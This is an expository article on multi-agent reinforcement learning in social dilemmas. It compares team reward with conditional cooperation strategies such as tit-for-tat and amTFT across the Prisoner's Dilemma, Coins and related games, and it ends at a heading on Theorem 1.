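# Conditional cooperation and team reward among learning agents with different principals

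## Social dilemmas, team reward and conditional cooperation

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by defecting, though all do better if all cooperate. In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1984) gives the example of two countries with tariffs against each other. Both would gain if both tariffs were removed, but each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does. When computer programs learn by trial and error in social dilemmas, each from only its own reward, they often end up with an outcome that is bad for all of them.

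Researchers have worked on two remedies for social dilemmas. Team reward trains every agent on the sum of all agents' rewards. Under conditional cooperation, each agent keeps its own reward and cooperates only as long as its partner does.

How team reward and conditional cooperation compare depends a good deal on whom the agents work for. An agent's principal is the person or organisation that it acts for and that chooses how to train it. A single principal who owns all the agents can give them any training signal it likes. When the agents have different principals, no one can choose the signal for all of them, and an agent that looks after the whole group may be easily exploited by one that does not.

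### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players who each make one choice. In the original story, two prisoners must each decide whether to inform on the other (defect) or stay silent (cooperate), without knowing what the other will do. Each cell of the table lists the player's own payoff first and the partner's second.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
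| Player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets 4 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating, while against a defector it gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is therefore better either way, but two players who both reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3 each. (Axelrod gave the lone defector 5, which preserves the dilemma.) The usual definition also requires two cooperators to earn more together than a defector and its victim. Here they earn 6 against 4, so a pair cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

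### Markov games and Coins

Most situations that learning agents face involve more than one choice. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Its policy is the rule it currently follows, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state of the world. A value function gives the total reward an agent can expect from a given state onwards, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones.

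A Markov game places several such agents in one world. *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) defines the two-player case as a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after both players act, and a reward function for each player. The value of state s to player 1 is V₁(s, π₁, π₂), where π₁ and π₂ are the players' policies.

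That formula includes the partner's policy, which causes most of the difficulty. A lone learner has one quantity to maximise, but a Markov game has one value function per agent, and each depends on all the agents' policies. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) stresses that this leaves no single number to optimise. If the world has only one state, the Markov game becomes a repeated game, such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. If all agents have the same reward, it becomes a team problem, which does have a single number to optimise.

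Lerer and Peysakhovich call a pair of policies cooperative when it maximises V₁ + V₂, the sum of the two players' values. They call a Markov game a social dilemma when no cooperative pair is an equilibrium, meaning that in every such pair at least one player could do better by changing policy while the other keeps the same policy. They defend the sum as a natural target for symmetric games and assume that every cooperative pair divides the total in the same way. Without that assumption, the players would have to settle how to divide the total as well as whether to cooperate, and two principals in unequal positions might well disagree about whether to maximise the total.

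Lerer and Peysakhovich's main example is a game called Coins. Two players, each with a colour, move around a 5×5 board where coins of both colours appear from time to time. A player who steps on a coin of either colour gets 1 point, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The game has a small chance of ending at each step, set so that an average game lasts 500 steps.

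Taking the partner's coin therefore earns the taker 1 point but lowers the pair's joint score by 1. The pair does best when each player collects only its own colour, but a partner's coin one step away is tempting. If both players take every coin they can reach, and each coin is equally likely to go to either of them, half of the coins add a point to the joint score and the other half subtract one. The joint score then averages about zero, however many coins they collect. Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), who rebuilt the game at DeepMind for *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, put the best possible joint score in their version at about 50 for a 500-step episode.

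In games like Coins, cooperation is a course of behaviour over many steps, since no single move is labelled "cooperate". A blue player that steps towards a red coin may be setting out to take its partner's coin or just taking a short route to a blue one. *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes cooperation as one of a set of "temporally extended policies". An agent has to learn what cooperating consists of before it can do it, and it has to judge from its partner's movements whether the partner is cooperating too.

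An agent also needs memory to cooperate conditionally. An image of the current board shows where the coins are but not who took whose coins earlier, so an agent that sees only this image cannot reward or punish past conduct. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that lasting cooperation is then impossible. Memory alone does not solve the problem, since two players who always defect are still in equilibrium when both remember everything.

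### Who controls the agents

Both remedies can start from self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself or agents trained the same way. In ordinary self-play, each agent receives its own reward and treats the other as part of the environment. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained agents this way in Coins, the agents learned to take coins of every colour, which is the defecting policy. When they gave both agents the sum of the two rewards, the agents learned to take only coins of their own colour, which is the cooperative policy.

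The second of these training runs is team reward. Lerer and Peysakhovich observe that it amounts to having one super-agent control both players and maximize a single reward, which is why the standard convergence guarantees of reinforcement learning apply to it but not, in general, to selfish self-play. Team reward is a form of reward sharing, in which an agent's training signal puts some weight on other agents' rewards. In team reward, all the weights are equal.

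A conditional cooperator cooperates with a particular partner only while some condition holds, and designs differ in that condition. Tit-for-tat, the classic rule for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT) uses an estimate of how much the partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy, while consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) checks whether the agent's own accumulated reward has stayed above a threshold. Both switch between a cooperative and a defecting policy learned in self-play. Because the cooperative policy is trained on team reward, team reward is part of these strategies as well as an alternative to them, and the disagreement is over whether to deploy an agent with the cooperative policy alone.

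That depends on whether one is training a set of agents that are all under one's own control or building an agent that will meet agents under somebody else's. The literature often conflates these two problems. In Coins, for example, stealing a coin lowers the players' combined score by one point, so a person who owns both players has good reason to train both on the total. If the players have different owners, each owner cares about its own player's score, and an owner who trains its player on the total has no assurance that the other has done the same.

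*An Efficient Approach for Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning Problems* (2025) defines an optimal policy in a Markov game as one that maximises the collective reward of all agents. This is sensible for a team with one owner, but with two owners it assumes that both want to maximise collective reward, which they might disagree about.

Eccles and colleagues give three reasons for preferring reciprocity to team reward. Agents rewarded for the group's results can become lazy, because they collect reward for work that others did. Selfish learners can free-ride on a society of agents that all pursue the collective reward. And in many real situations an agent has no direct access to other agents' reward functions, so it could not compute the group's total reward. Laziness can be a problem even when a single principal owns all the agents. The other two problems arise mainly when the agents have different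 principals, so they matter little to a company that trains all its own agents in its own simulator.

Lerer and Peysakhovich clearly address the second question. During training, their agent has the game to itself and can learn anything from it. It then plays once with an unknown partner. They contrast this with older mathematical work on finding equilibria in repeated games (what all the players together might settle on). They instead want a good strategy for one agent whose designer doesn't control the others.

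### Tit-for-tat as the standard

Axelrod had asked the same question about people, namely how someone should behave when they repeatedly face the same temptation with the same partner. He invited game theorists, and later readers of computer magazines, to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and played every program against every other. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport submitted, had the highest average score in both tournaments, which had 14 and 63 entries respectively.

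Repetition makes such a strategy possible, but only if the players do not know when the game will stop. If they know which round is last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Axelrod's other condition is that the next meeting must matter enough to make defection unprofitable, which he calls the shadow of the future.

Axelrod concluded from the tournaments that four properties tend to make a strategy succeed, and the designers of learning agents adopted them almost word for word. The strategy should be simple, so that a partner can recognise the pattern and adapt to it; nice, meaning that it is never the first to defect; provokable, meaning that it answers a defection with a defection; and forgiving, meaning that it is ready to return to cooperation afterwards. The value of provocability surprised Axelrod, who had begun the project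 believing that one should be slow to anger. The tournaments persuaded him that a prompt response is better, because a partner whose defections go unanswered for a while will conclude that it benefits from defecting.

Lerer and Peysakhovich count a social dilemma as solved when their agent has the virtues of tit-for-tat, which include clarity and forgiveness. Eccles and colleagues turn these virtues into requirements for a learning process. For example, to be clear, the agent must reciprocate within a single episode, because a partner that experiences the consequences only many games later cannot connect them with its actions. To be forgiving, the agent must discount its memory of past offences.

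For *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the tournament's surviving Fortran code running again and replayed it 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the replays, and a related but more elaborate strategy that had originally come third won most of the others. But the field suited tit-for-tat. The entrants knew it had won the first tournament, many had written programs to cooperate with it, and the average rate of cooperation was 75%. When Knight and colleagues combined the old entries with 209 newer strategies, the best original entry, which was not tit-for-tat, came sixteenth.

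Tit-for-tat does even worse against other sets of opponents. In *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) ran tournaments among random selections from 195 strategies. On a scale where 0 is first place and 1 is last, tit-for-tat's median rank in standard tournaments was 0.34, a respectable but unexceptional result. When each round had a good chance of being the last, outright defectors ranked highest, as expected when players have little future cooperation to lose.

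Tit-for-tat's most important weakness for learning agents is its sensitivity to noise. If a move occasionally comes out wrong, two tit-for-tat players can get stuck punishing each other's last punishment. Learned policies are never exact, and an agent that has to infer defection from steps on a board will sooner or later mistake an innocent step for a theft. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that tit-for-tat needs a perfect view of what the partner does and a perfect understanding of what each action will lead to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it has both automatically. The four properties are therefore best read as design goals with a decent record, and copying the partner's last move is only one way to meet them.

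Tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a single match, as *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* points out, because it never defects more often than the partner does. It wins tournaments by doing well together with many partners. This suits a principal who wants a high score, but one who wants to finish ahead of a particular rival will want a different strategy.

### Efficiency and robustness to exploitation

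The approaches can be compared on efficiency and robustness to exploitation. Efficiency is the share of the attainable social welfare (the sum of all players' rewards) that the agents reach. Robustness to exploitation is how little an agent loses when its partner defects. Lerer and Peysakhovich score efficiency with SelfMatch, an agent's payoff against a copy of itself. They score robustness with Safety, an agent's payoff against a defector minus what a defector would have got in its place. A Safety of zero means no loss, and a large negative value means that the partner is exploiting the agent.

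Over 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs above, the scores come out as follows.

| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 300 | −100 |
| Always defect | 100 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 300 | −1 |

Tit-for-tat loses one point to a defector, in the opening round, and loses none against another tit-for-tat player. An agent that always follows the cooperative policy behaves like the strategy in the first row.

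Both scores are incomplete when principals differ. SelfMatch assumes that the partner is a copy of the agent, but another principal has no obligation to supply one. Safety tests the agent against one defector with a fixed policy, but a partner that keeps learning may find a weakness that this defector never tried to exploit. The last row of the table also doesn't carry over directly to Coins, because there the agent must first decide what counts as a defection. If it is too suspicious, it stops cooperating with honest partners, which lowers its SelfMatch score. If it is too patient, a defector can keep taking its coins, which lowers its Safety score.

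## What team reward and reciprocity do to incentives

Team reward changes the numbers that an agent learns from. If both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma above receive the sum of the two rewards, the payoff table becomes:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 6, 6 | 4, 4 |
| Player defects | 4, 4 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating now earns 6 against a cooperator and 4 against a defector, while defecting earns 4 and 2. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning it is the better action whatever the partner does. An agent that learns from these totals needs no memory and no judgement of its partner. It will also keep cooperating with a partner that exploits it, because the partner's 4 points count in full towards its own training signal.

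Tit-for-tat leaves the payoffs unchanged and deters defection through retaliation in later rounds, whereas team reward changes the payoffs themselves and so works even in a game that the agents play only once.

### The smallest transfer that is enough

Team reward shares more of the players' earnings than is needed to make cooperation a best reply. Suppose each player gives its partner a share s of what it earns. In this game, defecting always adds 1 point to the defector's earnings and takes 3 points from the partner's. The defector keeps only 1 − s of the extra point, and it loses 3s because the partner has less to share. Cooperation is therefore a best reply when 3s ≥ 1 − s, which means s ≥ 1/4.

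At s = 1/4 the two actions tie, each earning 3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. With any larger share, cooperation is strictly better. At s = 1/2 each player receives half of the total. This gives the same incentives as team reward, because halving every payoff doesn't change which action is best.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) give this result for the same game (they count the share a player keeps, so their figure is 3/4) and extend it to any number of players. Their method lets each player promise different shares to different partners. It looks for the shares that maximise the smallest fraction any player keeps of its own reward, provided that no player gains by defecting after the transfers, whatever the others do. These conditions are linear in the shares, so a linear program can find the answer, but the number of conditions grows exponentially with the number of players.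 On a laptop, a game with 17 players took 86 seconds, and each additional player roughly tripled the time.

How much reward players must transfer depends on who benefits from whose cooperation. Suppose a player who cooperates still loses 1 point and the other players gain 3 points in total, split evenly among them. Under the formula Willis and colleagues derive, each player must give away 2/5 of their reward in a group of three, 3/4 in a group of ten, and about 97% in a group of a hundred. If each player's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, giving away 1/4 is enough in a group of any size, provided each player gives that share to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits them.

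Equal shares can also fail. Willis and colleagues describe a three-player game in which the group does best when two players cooperate and one defects. Equal sharing can make all three such outcomes equilibria, but the players still have to work out which of them will defect. If they choose the defector beforehand, unequal transfers can make the chosen outcome dominant, though each player then keeps only 3/11 of its own reward.

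The linear program needs a complete payoff table, which nobody can write down for a large Markov game. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) therefore estimates the threshold for games from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test environments. Some of these games turned out not to be social dilemmas. In the rest, agents that exchanged rewards at the estimated level learned equilibria with good social welfare.

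### When principals choose the agent

All this assumes that someone can set both agents' rewards. Suppose instead that two principals each choose an agent, and the agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. After each round, there is a 0.9 probability of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average. Each principal can choose a team-reward agent, which always cooperates; an agent that always defects; or a tit-for-tat agent. The principals care about the original rewards, and their expected totals are as follows, with the row principal's total first:

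| | Team reward | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 0, 40 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 9, 13 |
| Always defect | 40, 0 | 13, 9 | 10, 10 |

Tit-for-tat scores 0 against the defector's 4 in the opening round, and then both agents get 1 point in each later round, of which there are nine on average. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025) analyses the same three strategies with the same payoffs and continuation probability.

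Two team-reward agents are not in equilibrium, because either principal can switch to a defector and get 40 instead of 30. Two tit-for-tat agents are in equilibrium, because a principal who switches to a defector gets 13 instead of 30, and one who switches to team reward still gets 30. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a principal who switches to tit-for-tat while the other keeps defecting drops from 10 to 9.

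García and Traulsen are right that mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium in this game when agents make no mistakes. An equilibrium only requires that no player can gain by switching, and in this table tit-for-tat and always cooperating both earn 30 against tit-for-tat. Lerer and Peysakhovich deny that it is an equilibrium because they take always cooperating to be the best response to tit-for-tat. Once agents make mistakes, always cooperating does earn more.

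The equilibrium also depends on patience. A partner can cheat tit-for-tat by defecting in every round, or by alternating between defecting and cooperating through the punishment. With these payoffs, neither raises its total payoff once the continuation probability reaches 1/3. With Axelrod's payoff of 5 for the lone defector, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* puts the thresholds at 1/2 for permanent defection and 2/3 for alternation. Grim trigger, which defects forever after a single defection, needs only 1/2 with the same payoffs. Tit-for-tat needs more patient players because it punishes for one round at a time.

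### How defectors get back in

The tie between tit-for-tat and team reward makes cooperation vulnerable to defectors when there are many principals. Suppose agents meet at random and principals tend to copy whatever has done well. In a population of tit-for-tat agents, a team-reward agent earns the same as the others, so team reward can spread by chance. A lone defector earns 13 from each tit-for-tat agent it meets and 40 from each team-reward agent, while the cooperators earn 30 from one another. The defector does better than the cooperators once team-reward agents make up more than 17/27 of the population, or about 63%.

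García and Traulsen simulated this with 20 players who copied successful strategies and occasionally tried one at random. The population spent much of its time in mixtures of tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation, where everybody cooperates. Defectors could invade once drift had produced enough unconditional cooperators. Tit-for-tat can recover because its agents earn so much from one another. By the totals above, it does better than defection when more than 1/18 of the population plays it and the rest defect.

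García and van Veelen (2018) argue in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* that no conditional strategy avoids the problem. For any equilibrium strategy in the repeated game, some other strategy does equally well against it, spreads by drift and lets in a third strategy that could not have invaded alone. They expect cycles of cooperation and defection however sophisticated the players are, and think the level of cooperation depends more on how players explore new strategies. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* is somewhat more encouraging. When cooperating takes little from a player relative to the benefit it gives, the strategies that sustain cooperation take up more of the space of possible strategies than those that sustain defection, so a strategy picked at random is more likely to resemble a cooperative one. This advantage grows with longer memory.

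Principals can look ahead instead of just copying each other, and one who expects defectors to appear has a reason to keep tit-for-tat even while it earns nothing extra. But a conditional cooperator is also harder to build, because it has to learn when and how to punish. García and Traulsen describe a model by Imhof and colleagues in which tit-for-tat's complexity slightly lowers its payoff. Unconditional cooperators then do better than the tit-for-tat players around them and can spread without relying on drift, which makes the cycle more regular.

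### What an enforceable contract would change

Training an agent on the sum of the rewards changes its training signal but not what its principal receives. A contract that redistributes the actual rewards changes both. If the two principals bind themselves to each take half of the joint total, the game of choosing agents changes considerably. The table gives what each principal receives.

| | Team reward | Tit-for-tat | Always defect |
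|---|---|---|---|
| Team reward | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 11 |
| Always defect | 20 | 11 | 10 |

Team reward now does at least as well as either alternative against every partner. Tit-for-tat now does worse than team reward against a defector, because retaliation destroys income that the retaliator partly owns. A contract would therefore remove the main reason for building a conditional cooperator. It would also work in a game with a known last round, where reciprocity breaks down from the last round backward.

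The requirements are demanding, though. Willis and colleagues assume rational players, a currency they all value equally, and some means of enforcement, such as the courts or a smart contract (code that carries out the transfer automatically). They also mention program games, in which each party submits a program that the others' programs can inspect before play begins.

The principals must also agree on the terms. Willis and colleagues take the same dilemma and triple one player's payoffs, so that mutual cooperation is worth 9 to that player and 3 to the other. The smallest transfers that secure cooperation leave both players with 6. The richer player might well object and propose that it defect while the other cooperates, and that they split the total 9 to 3. The combined payoff would be almost as high, and the poorer player would still get three times what it gets from mutual defection.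 Either contract ends the dilemma, so the principals have to bargain over which one to adopt.

Signing a contract is not always rational. In Chicken, a game in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players, a player who expects its partner to back down can expect 4 points without a contract but only 3 with one. Social welfare includes only the players' payoffs, so a contract that helps two firms cooperate may harm their customers.

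A third party could also supply the money. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds an outside payer to Coins, on a 7×7 board. The payer offers the two players money for particular behaviour, trying to maximise their joint reward while paying as little as possible. This avoids a negotiation between the players but requires a willing payer whom both sides accept. During training, the payer first learns with direct access to the players' own estimates of what their actions are worth, which rival organisations may be reluctant to share.

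### The folk theorem

Without a contract, principals have to rely on the repetition of the game, which supports many more equilibria than the two in the table of agents. According to the folk theorem, players of the infinitely repeated game who are patient enough can sustain in equilibrium any average payoffs that some mixture of joint moves could produce, provided that each player gets more than its minmax value. A player's minmax value is the lowest payoff that the others can hold it to. In this Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 point a round, because a player can always get at least that much by defecting.

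*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives Fudenberg and Maskin's 1986 version of the folk theorem. The theorem assumes that everyone sees every move, that the players share a source of random signals, and that their payoffs can vary independently enough to reward or punish each player separately. The equilibria are subgame perfect, meaning that carrying out a threat is in the players' interest if the occasion arises.

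Some of these equilibria are very unequal. Suppose agents A and B follow a shared random signal. In 40% of rounds both cooperate, and in the other 60% A defects while B cooperates. If either departs from this scheme, both defect in every later round. A averages 3.6 points a round and B averages 1.2. With a continuation probability of 0.9, B still does best by complying, even in a round when A is due to defect, because complying brings an expected 10.8 points from that round on and defecting brings 10. B's principal gets 12 points on average, compared with 30 under mutual tit-for-tat.

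In 2012 Press and Dyson found strategies that remember only the previous round and can impose an unequal division without any agreement. These extortion strategies fix the ratio between the two players' gains whatever the partner does, so a partner that learns only to maximise its own reward ends up behaving as the extorter wants.

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the folk theorem to stochastic games, the economists' name for Markov games. These are harder to analyse because a player that deviates may also change the state in which the others respond. For very patient players, Dutta still found the same general pattern as in ordinary repeated games. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, studied players who see only a noisy public signal of each other's moves. They required that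 no single player can lock the game into part of its state space, so that today's state hardly matters in the distant future. A fishery that one player could empty for good would break this condition, since no later punishment or reward could restore the fish.

When agents can reciprocate, cooperation is an equilibrium, but so is almost every other outcome. Willis and colleagues point out that strategic play adds cooperative equilibria without removing the bad ones, and that players may disagree about which equilibrium to aim for. Even if two principals both deploy sensible conditional cooperators, the agents can fail to cooperate if each treats the other's idea of a fair division as a defection.

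Reporting only that a pair of agents has reached an equilibrium is not very informative. Rasmusen (1992), in *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games*, shows that equilibrium puts almost no restriction on what an observer might see over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. Experimenters therefore have to report which outcome their agents reached, and how much memory and patience the agents had. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* notes that changing only the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, can turn defection into cooperation.

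Team reward can also leave more than one equilibrium. The same work gives a game in which two agents share every payoff and each has three actions. If they choose the same action, they get 10, 6 or 4, depending on the action, but if one chooses the action worth 10 and the other the action worth 6, they lose 20. While its partner is still exploring at random, each agent does best on average with the action worth 4, and a pair that learns independently can get stuck there. The agents then miss more than half of the available reward even though their interests are perfectly aligned. This can't happen in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because cooperation is dominant once the payoffs are summed.

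### The cost of mistakes

So far, every move has followed the agent's strategy. If moves occasionally come out wrong, a single mistake during mutual cooperation makes two tit-for-tat agents take turns defecting, and they average 2 points each per round until the next mistake. That mistake is equally likely to restore cooperation or lead to mutual defection, and a mistake during mutual defection starts the alternation again. In the long run, the agents spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in alternation, which also averages 2 points each per round.

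*Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that two players would earn the same by tossing a coin for every move. Errors hardly hurt unconditional cooperators, who average 2.98 with a 1% chance of error, because a mistaken move affects only the round in which it occurs.

The damage builds up slowly. If e is the chance of error, each agent in a tit-for-tat pair earns an average of 2 + (1 − 2e)ᵗ points in round t. With e at 1%, this is 2.98 in the first round, about 2.5 by round 35 and 2.13 by round 100. In games that last ten rounds on average, each agent totals about 28.3 points, compared with 29.8 for each of two unconditional cooperators. In games of several hundred rounds, the tit-for-tat pair loses about half of what cooperation is worth.

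Allowing for mistakes also resolves the disagreement with Lerer and Peysakhovich. Against a tit-for-tat partner with the same 1% error rate, an unconditional cooperator averages about 29.5 points in the ten-round game, while a tit-for-tat player averages only 28.3. Always cooperating is indeed the best reply, and mutual tit-for-tat is no longer an equilibrium. Team-reward agents then have an advantage among tit-for-tat agents, so they spread faster than they would by drift alone.

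*Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* finds the same pattern when players take turns. With occasional errors, two tit-for-tat players score 104.5 each, while two unconditional cooperators score 190 each. Against tit-for-tat, an unconditional cooperator scores 176.6, far more than another tit-for-tat player would.

Strategies that recover from errors tend to protect less against defectors. Forgiver corrects errors and scores 174.8 against a copy of itself in that game, but it loses 36.1 points against an unconditional defector, while tit-for-tat still earns 5.1. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a good payoff and changes it after a bad one. When both players move at once, this brings a pair back to cooperation two rounds after a slip. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, it keeps returning to cooperation against a defector and averages only half a point a round.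 It also fails to correct errors when the players take turns, and two such players score just 106.5.

If mistakes are extremely rare, the problem is small. *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* finds that almost all of its cooperative strategies then remain approximate equilibria, meaning nobody can gain much by leaving them. Learned policies are unlikely to be that accurate.

### Does team reward solve the dilemma?

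Some researchers regard team reward as a solution to social dilemmas, and others object that it just substitutes a different game. The table of agents illustrates the objection. Without tit-for-tat, each principal chooses between a team-reward agent and a defector. The principals get 30 each if both choose team-reward agents and 10 each if both choose defectors. If they choose differently, the one with the defector gets 40 and the other gets 0. These are the payoffs of the original Prisoner's Dilemma multiplied by ten, so training on the sum removes the dilemma for the agents but not for their principals.

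Willis and colleagues make a related complaint about reward shaping, which adds terms to an agent's training signal to encourage some behaviour. They argue that shaping often leaves the source of the extra reward unspecified, and that a self-interested party may have no reason to adopt it. On this view, when agents trained on the total reward learn to cooperate, the experiment shows only that reinforcement learning can find a dominant action when one exists.

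Team reward can be defended on the grounds that people usually deal with social dilemmas by changing the game. Villagers who are overcutting a shared forest may agree to share out the timber, so that nobody gains much by felling an extra tree. This changes their payoffs, but few people would say that it fails to solve their problem. Willis and colleagues call a dilemma resolved when the outcome with the highest social welfare has become dominant, and they achieve this through transfers. Reciprocity does not meet this standard, because mutual defection remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. It meets only a weaker one, which Willis and colleagues attribute to Apt and Schäfer, that the best outcome should be an equilibrium.

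A team-reward agent has no defence against a defector, so team reward does not meet the standard that Lerer and Peysakhovich set for a single agent facing an unknown partner.

Asking whose payoffs have changed resolves much of the dispute. When one principal owns all the agents, that principal wants the highest total payoff, and no dilemma remains once the agents maximise it. The same is true of separate principals bound by an enforceable transfer. If separate principals have changed only their agents' training signals, the objection seems correct, because the principals now face the dilemma when they choose those signals. Research on learning equilibria studies that choice as a game in its own right.

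In some games, however, even a selfish principal can train its agent partly for the group without losing by it. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026) studies agents that run appliances for human principals in a market where one user's restraint lowers prices for the others. Agents that learned only from their own costs tended towards the worse equilibria. With an added reward term for cooperation, they found the socially best equilibrium more often, and in a simple version of the game they learned to take turns. Since the better outcome was already an equilibrium, no principal could have gained by switching away from it on its own. The added term helped the agents find it, as it can in the Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, unlike in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

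## How amTFT and CCC work

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat and consequentialist conditional cooperation both switch between two policies learned in self-play, a cooperative one trained on the summed reward and a defecting one trained on individual reward. Both methods use team reward in training, but the deployed agent no longer aims to maximize the group's total.

A conditional cooperator relies on policies learned through team-reward training, so faults in that training carry over to it. Peysakhovich and Lerer had this problem with Fishery, a game in which two agents live on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other. Fish appear young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the pair does best when each agent leaves the young fish for its partner. Methods that rely on a learned value function failed to find this policy,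 probably because the agents had no memory. They could not distinguish having just eaten a young fish from having let it swim across, although the two are worth very different amounts to the pair. A simpler method, which adjusts the policy directly from the rewards collected in batches of games, did find it.

Training on the sum also requires knowing the partner's reward. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies principals who train their agents separately and deploy them without coordinating. The paper assumes that each player fully knows the other's rewards, because amTFT needs this information in both training and deployment. It acknowledges that this may be unrealistic, since principals may not disclose their preferences honestly.

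*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) explores a way around this for agents that have a social term in their training signal. The learners use a self-referenced estimate in place of the other agents' true rewards, and the experiments compare them with learners that receive the true rewards. One question is whether the estimate is still useful when the agents' rewards differ. This case matters most for separate principals, and it is also where a self-referenced estimate seems most likely to mislead.

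### amTFT and the debit

An amTFT agent starts by following the cooperative policy. When its partner deviates from this policy, the agent calculates a debit, which is how much the partner gained by deviating.

Suppose the agent is player 1 and the partner is player 2. Let Q₂(s, a) be the total reward that player 2 can expect if it takes action a in state s and both players follow the cooperative policy from then on. If the cooperative policy would have chosen action c and the partner chose a, the debit is

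d = Q₂(s, a) − Q₂(s, c).

Suppose the red player in Coins is next to a blue coin and takes it. It gets 1 point that cooperating would not have given it, so the debit is about 1, minus the value of any red coins it misses because of the detour. One step earlier, when the red player had only moved towards the blue coin, the debit was about zero or slightly negative, because the calculation assumes that the red player will immediately go back to cooperating and leave the blue coin alone. The agent therefore doesn't need to guess where its partner is heading, since the partner gains nothing from approaching a coin until it takes it.

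The agent still has to estimate Q₂. A neural network can learn to predict it, but such a network is hard to train, and a debit is often a small difference between two large totals. Lerer and Peysakhovich instead use paired rollouts. From the state in which the partner moved, the agent simulates one batch of games that starts with the partner's actual action and another that starts with the cooperative action. Both players follow the cooperative policy for the rest of each game. The estimated debit is the partner's average reward in the first batch minus that in the second.

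These estimates contain errors, so the agent adds up the debits and punishes only when the total exceeds a threshold T. A higher T makes the agent less likely to punish an honest partner, but a partner that stops just short of the threshold keeps what it has gained.

The right threshold also depends on the length of the game, because errors accumulate. Suppose each estimate is off by about 0.05, equally often in either direction. The running total will typically drift by about 0.5 after 100 turns and by about 1 after 400, even if the partner has done nothing wrong. In a long enough game, an honest partner's total will cross any fixed threshold.

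### How long amTFT punishes

Once the total debit exceeds T, the agent follows the defecting policy for k turns, clears the debit and returns to cooperation. It chooses k so that the punishment costs the partner more than α times what it gained:

V₂(both cooperate) − V₂(both defect for k turns, then cooperate) > α × d.

V₂ is the partner's expected total reward from the state in which the punishment starts, and α is a number above 1 that the designer chooses. Lerer and Peysakhovich print the inequality with its sign reversed when they introduce this rule. The reversed inequality would require the punishment to leave the partner better off than continued cooperation, which is impossible when mutual defection is worse for the partner. The proof in their appendix has the two values in the right order.

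Suppose the partner gains 1 point by defecting, α is 2, and the partner loses 0.3 points in each turn of punishment. It then has to lose more than 2 points in total. It loses 1.8 in six turns and 2.1 in seven, so k = 7, and it ends up 1.1 points worse off than if it had cooperated. If α were only just above 1, four turns would be enough. The three extra turns protect against bad estimates. If the partner had gained 2 points when the agent estimated 1, it would still lose slightly more in seven turns than it had gained.

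These figures ignore discounting. If each turn counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the partner loses about 1.57 points over seven turns, and k has to rise to 11. At a discount factor of 0.85 or below, no punishment is long enough, because even a permanent loss of 0.3 points a turn adds up to no more than 2 points after discounting. Unlike tit-for-tat, amTFT can adjust the length of the punishment to the size of the gain and the partner's patience.

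Punishments in Coins may have to be quite long. In the DeepMind version of the game, each player earns about 0.05 points a step under cooperation and about zero under mutual defection, so the partner loses about 0.05 points for each step of punishment. With α at 2, punishing the theft of a coin worth 1 point takes just over 40 steps, during which the agent also gives up about 2 points.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, amTFT is close to ordinary tit-for-tat. The partner gains 1 point by defecting against a cooperator and loses 2 points in a round of mutual defection, compared with mutual cooperation. If α is between 1 and 2 and the threshold is below 1, the agent punishes each defection for exactly one round.

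### What Theorem 1 guarantees

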